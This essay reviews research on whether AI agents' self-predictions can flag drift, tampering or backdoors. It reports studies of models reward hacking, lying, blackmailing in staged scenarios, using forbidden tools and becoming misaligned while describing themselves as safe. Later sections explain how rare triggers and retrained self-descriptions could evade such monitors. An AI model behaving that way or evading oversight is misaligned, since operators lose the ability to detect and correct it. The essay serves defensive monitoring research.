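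This is a serious problem for the cross-prediction test, because Llama 70B and GPT-4o come from different companies and are far from identical. But it does not refute the test. Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues had found little self-prediction without such training. Song and colleagues also measured the probabilities of sentences, which are very different from an agent's decisions, and they accept that larger or closed models might give a different result. A more direct test would be to train a model nearly identical to Llama 70B to predict Llama 70B's behaviour.

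If the similarity explanation is right, and models predict an agent well because they are similar to it, then a frozen copy of the original model should predict the agent about as well as the agent predicts itself. To use a frozen copy, an operator would have to pay to keep and run a second model, and would need either access to the weights or a provider that keeps old versions available.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. They had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after an instruction to write a crazy sentence and "low"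 after an instruction to write a factual one, regardless of the real setting. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and no better than that of other models judging the same sentences.

Temperature is a hard case because it acts on the output probabilities after the network has calculated them, so there is little inside the model to report. The same researchers acknowledge that Binder and colleagues found evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models. But the researchers' own definition matches the comparison an operator has to make, since questioning the agent is worthwhile only if an outside predictor using the same amount of compute does worse.

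### A test suite from 2026

More recent models appear to predict themselves to some extent without special training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, built a suite of 796 test items in four tasks:

- The model predicts a particular word near the start of its response.
- It reads an ethical dilemma and, without reasoning in writing, predicts the choice it would make after doing so.
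- It reads one of its own responses and picks out the wording of the question that produced it.
- It writes ten clues to a secret word, from which a fresh copy of the same model has to guess the word.

Averaged over the suite, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021, so chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in fifty). Performance on one task did not reliably predict performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B was the best at predicting words, with 60.4%, and at predicting its choices in the dilemmas, but Grok 4.1 Fast was well ahead at recognising which question had led to a response. An operator would therefore have to check an agent's accuracy on the kind of question the alarm uses. Every model scored above 90% on the clue task, so it hardly separated them.

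This suite compares a model with other models in general, and Naphade and colleagues do not control for how similar the models are. The objection to the cross-prediction test therefore applies here too.

The dilemmas come closest to an agent's work, because the model makes its final choice after a long stretch of reasoning. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. GPT 5.2's predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate answers were, so the model was not just reporting its first reaction when it predicted its choice.

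They conclude that models have hidden access to their long-term behaviour, but the prediction prompt may simply make the model weigh the dilemma more carefully before answering, because it tells the model that it will reason step by step. Their analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, fits this explanation. With the prediction prompt, the model spread its attention over more of the text, and copying this pattern into the immediate-answer runs reproduced 23.9% of the shift in its preference. The result does not contradict the failures that Binder and colleagues found with long responses, since a yes/no choice is much easier to guess than the text of a film review.

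Self-prediction might also arise from ordinary training. Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its response would be an arbitrary word from a list of 50. Afterwards the model was better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", although the training had never included that question. For first words, however, a model can give the right answer by ignoring the question and starting its response as trained. Binder and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about a property of the response.

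The model's self-predictions moved in the same direction as its behaviour, whatever the mechanism. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a model's report as real introspection only if it would change when the state it describes changes. Lindsey found that Anthropic's Claude models sometimes met this condition but usually failed. Such failures are an advantage for an alarm based on current self-predictions, because predictions that don't change when behaviour does produce errors the alarm can detect.

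## How accurate are self-predictions of realistic behaviour?

After training, Binder and colleagues' models could often predict a feature of their own short responses. An operator needs predictions of more complicated behaviour, such as whether an agent will give in to a user, break a company rule or complete a job. Models predict this behaviour much less accurately, and their predictions can fail in three ways, each with a different effect on an alarm based on prediction errors.

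Suppose the shared-drive agent asks before 98% of its document deletions and 58% of its temporary-file deletions, but predicts 88% and 48%. This constant bias of 10 points does little harm to an alarm, because the operator can measure it during the baseline period and allow for it afterwards.

If the agent predicts 90% for both documents and temporary files, it has failed to rank them. With four documents for every temporary file, its average prediction is correct, but it is 8 points too low for documents and 32 points too high for temporary files. A change in the mix of files could then cause a false alarm again. Separate baselines for each kind of file would prevent this, except in situations the agent has never met, which were the main reason for asking it to predict its own behaviour.

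Predictions can also be unstable. If the agent predicts 98% and 58% this week but 80% and 40% next week, the error grows even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. A prediction might also happen to fall at the same time as the rate of the behaviour, hiding a real change.

### Nine kinds of behaviour

The broadest evidence comes from Blandfort and Pawar, who compared predictions with behaviour in nine evaluations. They divided each evaluation into types of situation, called conditions, and measured the rate of a behaviour in each. In the sycophancy evaluation, a condition is an exam subject. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on the subject, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. The rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. If it gets 16 questions right and abandons 4 of those answers, its rate for the subject is 25%.

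The other evaluations cover:

- accuracy on the same exam questions
- bias between demographic groups
- reward hacking, here choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- lying under pressure
- blackmail and similar misconduct in staged scenarios
- an airline customer-service agent making booking changes that the airline's policy forbids
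- the same agent handing the customer over to a human.

The researchers tested six small and mid-size models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran the larger ones with and without reasoning, which gives twelve entries. They compared fifteen prediction methods, choosing the settings for each method on one set of conditions and scoring it once on a held-out test set. Before scoring, they wrote down thirteen expected outcomes, of which nine proved correct, one partly correct and three wrong.

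The table shows how closely each main method's predictions correlated with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the rates, and 0 means no relation. The airline column covers forbidden booking changes, the behaviour most like deleting files without asking.

| What the prediction came from | All evaluations | Sycophancy | Airline policy |
|---|---|---|---|
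| Model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Model's answer about itself, given its own record | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Another model's answer, given the same record | 0.28 | 0.37 | −0.12 |
| Model's answer about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Same items, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.43 | −0.09 |
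| Average of other models' answers about themselves, given the same items | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.67 | −0.09 |

Given only a description, the models could barely predict where they would misbehave more. Chance variation in the measured rates does not explain this, because Blandfort and Pawar had already discarded the results with a low noise ceiling. Even when the models were given the exact test items, their typical self-prediction reached only 27% of the highest possible correlation, compared with 69% for other models' measured behaviour. The models were not answering at random either, since their repeated answers to the same question agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95.

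The airline column warrants more caution because it has only seven conditions per model, so chance affects it heavily. The models also saw only how each conversation opened, even when given the exact test items, so a poor prediction may mean that the rest was hard to predict even with accurate self-knowledge. All four agent evaluations had this limit.

Other models' behaviour, the best predictor overall, was useless here. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation in exam accuracy is specific to one model, since most models do badly on the same subjects. For the airline agent, the figure is up to about 97%. Other companies' agents therefore probably won't help an operator predict when the shared-drive agent will ask for confirmation.

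Researchers also tried predicting behaviour by staging realistic tests. They had another model write new scenarios from a description of each condition, ran the tested model through them and used the results as predictions. This was the most expensive method, and its average correlation was only 0.14. The correlation was much higher for blackmail and similar misconduct, at 0.56, but fell to 0.27 when the scenario writer was shown the real test items, because the new scenarios copied the format of the originals but rarely recreated the pressure that had led to misconduct.

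### Whose behaviour do the answers describe?

The models did just as well when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" as when it was about themselves, so the correlation of 0.24 is not good evidence of even modest self-knowledge. They may have learned from their training text how AI assistants tend to behave, and then described that behaviour in the first person.

The average of other models' answers scored higher still, at 0.35, but part of that lead may come from averaging, which cancels out some individual errors. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers against its own behaviour and against every other model's. If the answers contained private knowledge, they should best fit the model that gave them. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so the self-advantage was only 0.02. The 0.27 is slightly higher than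 the figure in the table because this comparison skips constant answers, which the table counts as zero.

Records of past behaviour gave the same result. When six of the models read their own and one another's records, their predictions correlated at 0.24 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with the others'. Models gained no advantage from having produced the record themselves.

Models may have some private knowledge of their own behaviour. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for what other models' behaviour could predict, self-predictions from the exact items still added a correlation of 0.12. They caution that some of this could be general insight into the items that the other models' average missed.

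Naphade and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, but their questions were about single responses. A rate across many situations may be harder for a model to predict. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's processing of one prompt can contain information about the response it is about to give, but doesn't tally what it would do across hundreds of prompts. That would explain both results, but neither group has tested it.

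If an agent's prediction of its own behaviour is mostly a forecast about AI agents in general, an operator has less reason to ask the agent itself. Any capable model can make that forecast, including one that an attacker cannot reach.

### Bias and wording

The one clear effect of asking a model about itself is a more flattering answer. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, though the gap narrowed to 9 points when they saw the exact test items. They also predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves than for others.

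The next table compares both kinds of prediction with what the models did. A negative figure means that the prediction was too low.

| Behaviour | Bias when asked about itself | Bias when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −2 points | +31 points |
| Sycophancy | −8 points | +5 points |
| Forbidden booking changes | −12 points | −5 points |
| Misconduct in staged scenarios | −33 points | −17 points |
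| Lying under pressure | −34 points | −19 points |
| Using a forbidden tool | −42 points | −35 points |

The bias varies too much between behaviours for an operator to measure it for one and apply the correction to another. The general question doesn't always produce the more accurate estimate either. For reward hacking, its answer was 31 points too high, while the average self-prediction was nearly right.

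The wording of a question can change the answer more than the choice of subject does. In a trial on the smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar added an explanation of how they measured reward hacking, which made clear that the model would be picking wrong answers for points. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's average prediction fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. An operator who later reworded a question could therefore create a large prediction error even if the agent hadn't changed. Repeated answers to a fixed question agree well, so keeping the wording the same after the baseline period is safest.

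The three larger models were not clearly better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation for self-predictions from a description was only 0.02 higher for the larger models (uncertainty range −0.12 to +0.17), so a small improvement is still possible. Reasoning helped two of the three when they saw the exact items, but it helped just as much when they were asked about AI agents in general.

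Some of the larger models could not be scored on certain evaluations because they never misbehaved, and a correlation is undefined without variation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 committed no misconduct in any of the 24 staged conditions, with 20 runs of each condition. An alarm would still work in such cases, because a single violation stands out when an agent predicts 0% and its measured rate has always been 0%. However, these models may have behaved well because they recognised a test, which Blandfort and Pawar say their controls cannot detect. Their study also used only public evaluations and low reasoning settings.

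### Agents forecasting their own success

Success is easier to check than most behaviour, because many tasks end in a clear result. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of success on 100 programming tasks. The tasks required changes to an average of 107 lines of code in four files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the work began, the second agent could read the code but not run it. During the work it saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished change.

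| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast, 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average forecast, 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Average forecast, 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

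Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks, but its average forecast of success was 99% before it attempted them and 77% afterwards. The forecasts made beforehand were so high that they left almost no room to separate easy tasks from hard ones. This may be less of a problem for an alarm than it seems, since a forecast that is always near 99% is at least constant.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. All three models scored slightly higher before the work than after it, although they had less information then. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, the agent forecast a 45% chance of success before the work because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After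 seeing the code, the reviewing agent raised the forecast to 82%, but the code failed.

The bias in an agent's forecasts can change over the course of a task. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast was 31 points too high a quarter of the way through, 10 points too low at three quarters and 34 points too high in the final review. The fall in confidence during the work was mostly uninformative, because average confidence fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Gemini 3 Pro may be an exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work. An operator would have to ask for the forecast at the same stage of every task, or the timing of the question would affect the error more than most changes in the agent would.

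Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving a forecast. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered forecasts by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 points on failed ones, which reduced the bias but did not improve the ranking. A simple statistical adjustment of the original forecasts removed more of the bias. For the other two models, forecasts fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones (18 points versus 5 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 16 versus 8 for Claude Opus 4.5). This suggests better ranking, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

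Agents are also overconfident outside programming. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asked agents running on GPT-5.1 to state their confidence at every step of simulated shopping, household and web tasks. In all five benchmarks, confidence at the last step was higher than the success rate. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the success rate among runs with similar confidence, was between 24 and 66 points. Part of the gap may arise because Matsnev asked whether the chosen action would bring the agent closer to completing the task, and an action can do that in a run that later fails.

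On the household tasks, the number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for the step confidences multiplied together. Failed runs were longer, and each additional confidence below 1 makes the product smaller. An operator who sees a good result from such a score should check whether the number of steps predicts failure equally well.

Asking for confidence may also reduce task success. Averaged over five models and five benchmarks, agents succeeded in 28.6% of tasks when they gave one confidence figure per step, and in 27.0% when they also had to keep a record of their uncertainty and judge whether the request was clear. Matsnev attributes the drop to the extra work, but a difference of 1.6 percentage points over about 2,500 runs per method could be mostly chance.

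### Confidence over the course of a run

An average over all steps can hide large underconfidence at some steps and large overconfidence at others. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave 300 questions to an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. The agent could search for articles and had at most six steps per question. At each step, it stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. The calibration error over all steps was 12.5 points, but stated confidence was 16.6 points below the success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth.

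The published figures imply that the agent's average confidence fell only slightly, from about 49% at the first step to 45% at the sixth. About 66% of all runs succeeded, but only 2 of the 15 that reached the sixth step did. The agent failed to take into account that a question still unanswered after five steps was probably hard.

Lin and colleagues then applied a standard correction to all the steps together. It cut the calibration error to 2.8 points but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged, because few runs reached the late steps. The shared-drive agent could have the same problem in a month of unusually long jobs, when more of its forecasts would come from late steps and its average error would grow without any drift. Separate baselines for early and late steps would prevent this. A step counter is again a useful comparison, since stated confidence did not consistently beat one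 across the four models Lin and colleagues tested.

These experiments show instability within a single task. They did not follow an unchanged agent for weeks or months, so they cannot show how much its prediction error would vary over the time an operator would monitor it for drift.

### Training confidence on outcomes

Operators could also train an agent to give better forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on simulated household tasks. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. The outcome Y was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the training rewarded each statement with

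r = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true probability of success is p, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The average reward is highest when c = p, so the agent does best by stating the true probability of success. If that probability is 20%, stating 20% gives an average reward of 0.84, and stating 50% gives 0.75. The main experiment used four versions of this reward, each with an extra term that affected the spread of the confidence values.

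On 128 new household tasks, the calibration error over all steps fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12. Much of this came from correcting the bias. Average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, much nearer the true level, because only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. (The agent succeeded in about 20% of attempts, but failed attempts were longer.)

The ranking improved less, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The clearest gain was at the first step. In a test without random sampling, the untrained agent had stated 50% for every task. After training, its first estimates partly separated the tasks it would solve from those it would not, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70.

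The agent had learned which tasks were hard for it, but training did not help it distinguish a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task. This limits the use of its confidence as an alarm, because tampering with one run does not change how hard the task is. To detect such tampering, the operator needs the agent's confidence to fall below its usual level for that task.

The gain therefore holds for new tasks of the kind used in training, at least for ranking them, but it is unclear whether it extends further. Hathidara repeated the live training in two other simulated environments. In a text adventure game, the agent became better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps, but a control experiment could not show that the confidence reward caused this. In an online shop, the agent succeeded so rarely (0.9% of attempts before training and 1.6% after) that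 the result provides little evidence.

Other experiments, on recorded runs, gave large gains in all three environments. But in two of those environments, the step number and output length together predicted success better than the trained confidence did.

Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment and never tested one in a different environment. An operator would have to train the shared-drive agent on results from that drive, and could not assume that the agent's confidence would stay accurate if the work changed.

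## Does the error grow when a model has been retrained or tampered with?

Inaccurate self-predictions can still help detect drift or tampering if their error stays steady until the agent changes and then grows. Whether the error grows depends on how the self-predictions change, if at all, when the agent's behaviour does.

Suppose the shared-drive agent asks before 90% of its deletions and predicts that rate correctly. Someone then retrains it to ask before only 60%. The operator, unaware of the change, asks the agent to predict its rate again. The agent may now predict 60%, still predict 90%, or give a figure in between.

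| What the self-prediction does | New self-prediction | Error of the new self-prediction | Fall in the self-prediction | Error of the stored prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the behaviour fully | 60% | 0 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| Follows halfway | 75% | 15 points | 15 points | 30 points |
| Stays put | 90% | 30 points | 0 points | 30 points |

The stored prediction of 90% is wrong by 30 points in every row because the tampering cannot change it. The agent's current self-prediction is wrong by 30 points only if it is still 90%.

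In each row, the third and fourth columns add up to the fifth. If p₀ is the stored prediction, p the current self-prediction and b the current behaviour, then

p₀ − b = (p − b) + (p₀ − p)

A change in behaviour therefore has to appear either as a gap between what the agent predicts it will do and what it does, or as a change in the prediction since the agent was last asked. An operator who checks only the gap will miss a change in behaviour if the prediction changes to match it.

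If an agent's self-prediction shifts half as far as its behaviour, a small change takes about four times as long to detect, because the number of observations needed rises roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two. Detecting a fall in confirmations from 90% to 87% would take about 500 deletions against a stored prediction. If the self-prediction fell by half as much, the same alarm would need about 2,000 deletions, or ten weeks of the agent's work.

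An operator can also miss tampering by recording only the size of the error and not its sign. For example, an agent might predict that it will ask 75% of the time but actually ask 90% of the time. If tampering lowers the actual rate to 60% and the prediction stays at 75%, the absolute error is still 15 points, but the signed error (prediction minus actual rate) goes from −15 to +15.

### Training on new behaviour

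Binder and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model's self-predictions change when its behaviour does. They took the version of GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts. These examples contained no hypothetical questions, so they did not train GPT-4o to describe its new behaviour.

The training also changed GPT-4o's answers to prompts it had not seen. In the researchers' illustration, a model that used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" now continues it with "China", so the second letter of its response changes from "o" to "h". Binder and colleagues asked the retrained model to predict properties of its responses to prompts on which its behaviour had changed, and compared each prediction with both the new behaviour and the old. The predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4%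 of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. GPT-4 gave a similar result, and GPT-3.5 a much weaker one.

Retraining could have produced this result by making the model's behaviour more uniform and so easier to guess. To check, the researchers removed items from the test set until always guessing the most common answer would have scored equally well before and after the change. The predictions still matched the new behaviour more often than the old.

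The model's answers partly reflected a change it had not been told about. Such introspection weakens an alarm based on current self-predictions, because it brings the error closer to the zero in the first row of the table.

These figures are not enough to conclude that the error grew. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time before the change and 35.4% afterwards, but the 49.4% comes from a different test set, which was not limited to prompts where behaviour later changed. If a little retraining changes the model's answer to a prompt, the model was probably nearly undecided on it to begin with, and may have predicted itself poorly there even before the change. A fair comparison needs the original model's success at predicting itself on the same prompts. The 21.7% is instead the retrained model's success at matching the old behaviour.

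The two percentages imply that at least 43% of the predictions matched neither behaviour, and more if some predictions matched both. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes. Others may come from the retraining, because Binder and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning on more examples made the models lose their ability to predict themselves. Losing that ability would raise the error, so an alarm might well detect an attacker who retrains the model heavily, but it might equally go off after a legitimate update. Early tests also suggested that mixing self-prediction examples into the new training data helps preserve the ability, and an attacker could do the same.

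### Training on self-predictions

Blandfort and Pawar tested the reverse by training models on statements about their own behaviour and then checking whether that behaviour had changed.

The behaviour was a tendency to answer "yes". In a large collection of questions about a model's attitudes, agreeing with an attitude sometimes means answering "yes" and sometimes "no". For each category of question, the researchers measured how much more often a model agreed when the agreeing answer was "yes". Raw rates of agreement are similar across models, but this difference varies between models, so general knowledge about AI assistants doesn't help much in predicting it.

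In each training example, the researchers showed the model several questions from one category and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct completion was the rate they had measured, such as 83. They trained four models this way and tested them on 40 categories left out of the training.

| Model | Change in behaviour | Correlation of self-predictions with own behaviour before training | Correlation of trained self-predictions with old behaviour | Correlation of trained self-predictions with new behaviour |
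|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 points | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 points | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5 points | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 points | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves, but the training also changed their behaviour. A trained model's predictions can therefore partly reflect how it behaved before training. Blandfort and Pawar give Llama as the example because its behaviour changed most, but their figures for Qwen show this better. Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour, while Llama's matched its new behaviour more closely. Gemma's and DeepSeek's behaviour changed so little that their predictions correlate almost equally with the old and the new.

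Self-predictions that lag behind behaviour, as Qwen's did, would help an alarm. It is unclear how much, because a correlation of 0.85 can occur with either a small or a large prediction error. Qwen's training also differed from most tampering because it taught the model its old rates directly, whereas an attacker who wants files deleted would train the model on examples of deletion.

Together, this experiment and Binder and colleagues' result show that training on behaviour changed the self-predictions and that training on self-predictions also changed the behaviour. Neither experiment shows that self-predictions shift by a fixed fraction of the change in behaviour, so an operator could not correct for the shift with a formula.

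Retraining can also make the error smaller. After the same training, Gemma's self-reports predicted its bias between demographic groups much better, with the correlation rising by 0.41. But the average behaviour of other models, which had not changed, also became a better predictor of Gemma's behaviour, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more like them. For a version of Llama trained with Binder and colleagues' method, this growing similarity accounted for the entire gain on the same test. An operator who investigates only when the error rises would mistake such a change for an improvement.

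The operator's choice of question also matters. That version of Llama improved from 45.8% to 73.6% accuracy in predicting properties of single responses, but its predictions of rates across groups of situations hardly improved (the average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.19). A model's ability to track changes in its next word is therefore weak evidence that it can track a change in how often it asks before deleting files.

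The error may also grow for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar list eight places between the operator's question and the final score where a prediction can go wrong, including how the model interprets the question, how it words its answer and how the operator scores the behaviour. Retraining could disturb several of these at once. Changing a setting can also increase the error. In one of their evaluations, Claude Sonnet 5 refused a question about its own behaviour with reasoning switched off, but answered the same question with reasoning switched on. A monitor that scored refusals as errors would have reported a change in the agent, although only the setting had changed.

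### Models that became harmful

These experiments changed fairly innocuous behaviour. Researchers have also studied how models describe themselves after emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated areas.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with false answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then tried to undo the damage by training the same models on correct answers or secure code.

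At each stage they measured three things on a scale from 0 to 1:

- For harmfulness, each model responded ten times to each of 320 provocative prompts, and a judge model scored the worst response.
- For intentions, the models chose between options in hypothetical situations, such as avoiding harm or accepting it to reach a goal. This is close to a self-prediction.
- For self-assessment, the models rated themselves as harmless or harmful. They did so in several ways, one of which was to answer in French if they were harmless and in German if they were harmful.

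The table averages over the three model sizes.

| Stage | Harmfulness | Harmful intentions | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| After false trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Before any of this training, the models' average harmfulness was 0.07 and they stated no harmful intentions. Their self-assessments across six traits, including honesty and helpfulness, averaged 0.04. These self-assessments rose and fell with the models' harmfulness, with a correlation of 0.79 across 15 versions.

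Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-reports can be a useful monitoring signal. The evidence gives good support for asking a model the same questions every week and investigating if the answers change. It gives much less support for comparing the answers with the model's behaviour. In the trivia models, the difference between harmfulness and self-assessment was only 0.09 when the models were at their worst and 0.29 after the repair, so an alarm based on that difference would have missed the damage and gone off only afterwards.

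The difference is also hard to interpret because the two scores measure different things. The harmfulness score of 0.71 is the average score of the worst of ten responses to provocation, and the self-assessment score of 0.62 combines several kinds of self-rating. Nobody asked the models to predict their harmfulness scores, so the difference between the two is not a prediction error.

Even a change in a model's answers can mislead. For the two smaller trivia models, the self-assessments and stated intentions fell after the repair, but much of the harmful behaviour remained. Harmfulness fell from 0.60 to 0.52 in the mid-size model and from 0.73 to 0.60 in the smallest. An operator who relied on the self-reports would have declared these models repaired. Comparing the self-reports with the models' behaviour would have been useful if both had been measured on the same scale.

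Vaugrante and colleagues also accept that the models may have learned to call themselves harmful as another bad behaviour, without examining themselves. A weekly questionnaire would detect this change either way. But if the models aren't examining themselves, it would detect tampering only when the attacker's training data happens to change how the model describes itself as well as how it behaves.

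### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

That dependence is a weakness. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six copies of an open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of bad data. In one test, they showed each copy descriptions of a well-behaved AI system and a badly behaved one and asked which it resembled, repeating the question 150 times per copy.

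The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports chose the badly behaved system in 96–100% of runs. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the well-behaved system every time, but they also gave harmful answers. When the researchers took the worst of ten responses to each prompt, 65% of the code model's responses were harmful, as were 97% of the security model's and 92% of the legal model's, compared with 87–93% for the first group.

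So the model's self-description changed along with its behaviour for some kinds of training data but not for others. An operator seldom knows what data an attacker has used, so could not tell in advance which pattern to expect.

The insecure-code model also mispredicted its own harmful answers. Weckauff and colleagues showed it one of its own responses next to an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. It picked its own response 97% of the time when that response was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. An alarm that compared this model's self-description with its behaviour would have had a large error to detect.

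On the graded self-assessments that Vaugrante and colleagues had used, the same three models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Their self-descriptions had partly changed, but the choice between two systems was too coarse to show it. A weekly questionnaire with only that choice would have found no change in any of the three. Asking for a stated rate or a rating on a scale is safer for detecting partial change.

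Weckauff and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to measuring the prediction error. Before answering a prompt, each model predicted how harmful a judge would find its answer, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful). Every model's predictions were too high when its answer was harmless and too low when it was harmful. The models that described themselves as badly behaved were no more accurate than the others.

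The researchers warn that this pattern may be a statistical effect rather than a sign of self-knowledge, because any weak predictor will tend to be too high for low scores and too low for high ones. A prediction stuck in the middle can still be useful for an alarm, though. Suppose a model always predicts 3. If its answers go from scoring 1 to scoring 5, the signed error goes from +2 to −2. The constant prediction works like a stored one, so the alarm needs no self-knowledge. Here too, the alarm must use the signed error, since the absolute error is 2 in both cases. Weckauff and colleagues report the errors separately for harmless and harmful answers, which is right for studying self-knowledge but doesn't show how the average error changed when the model became harmful.

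### Behaviour that waits for a rare trigger

In all these experiments the change affected much of the model's behaviour, but an attacker may prefer a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, the shared-drive agent might ask before deleting except when a folder's name contains a certain string of characters.

If one deletion in 500 involves such a folder, the agent's overall confirmation rate falls from 90% to about 89.8%. Over a year of 200 deletions a week, the backdoor would add about 19 unconfirmed deletions to the roughly 1,040 that would have happened anyway. Chance moves that total by about 30 in a typical year. The stored prediction is then no better than the current self-prediction, because neither differs noticeably from the behaviour.

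Splitting the predictions by kind of file would not help unless the operator happened to split them by the trigger. Hypothetical questions have the same limitation. If the operator asked about a folder and quoted its full name, including the trigger, the agent might predict that it would delete without asking. But the operator would have to include the trigger by luck, and anyone who already knew it could test the agent on such a folder.

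Models are bad at saying whether they have a trigger unless they are specially trained to, so asking the agent directly would be easier but unreliable. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes five models with different backdoors, none of which could name its own trigger before dedicated training. On a scale from 0 to 1, none scored above 0.008.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, also found that versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours, such as switching to French after a made-up marker, did not disclose them. Training can get models to disclose some of these behaviours, but it also leads to false reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved the French-switching model at five points during its fine-tuning and trained a separate reporting add-on for each. When the marker had a partial effect (0.26 on a scale where 1 means French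 after the marker and never otherwise), the reports mentioned the behaviour in response to at most 8% of the questions, compared with more than half once the effect had reached 0.70. A backdoor that works only some of the time could therefore go unreported even by a model trained to report its hidden behaviours.

If the operator logs individual errors as well as averages, a triggered deletion shows up as one large error. The agent normally asks before deleting a document about 98% of the time, so a deletion without confirmation is surprising. But the agent skips confirmation about one time in 50 even without a trigger, and by the time the operator investigates, the file may be gone.

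### When the attacker also changes the self-description

The other hard case is an attacker who knows about the monitor. Anyone who can retrain the agent's behaviour can presumably also retrain its answers about that behaviour, and the evidence suggests this takes little effort. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small addition to a model's weights, or a single vector added to its internal activity, was enough to give it something close to awareness of a learned behaviour. The paper warns that attackers could manipulate this ability.

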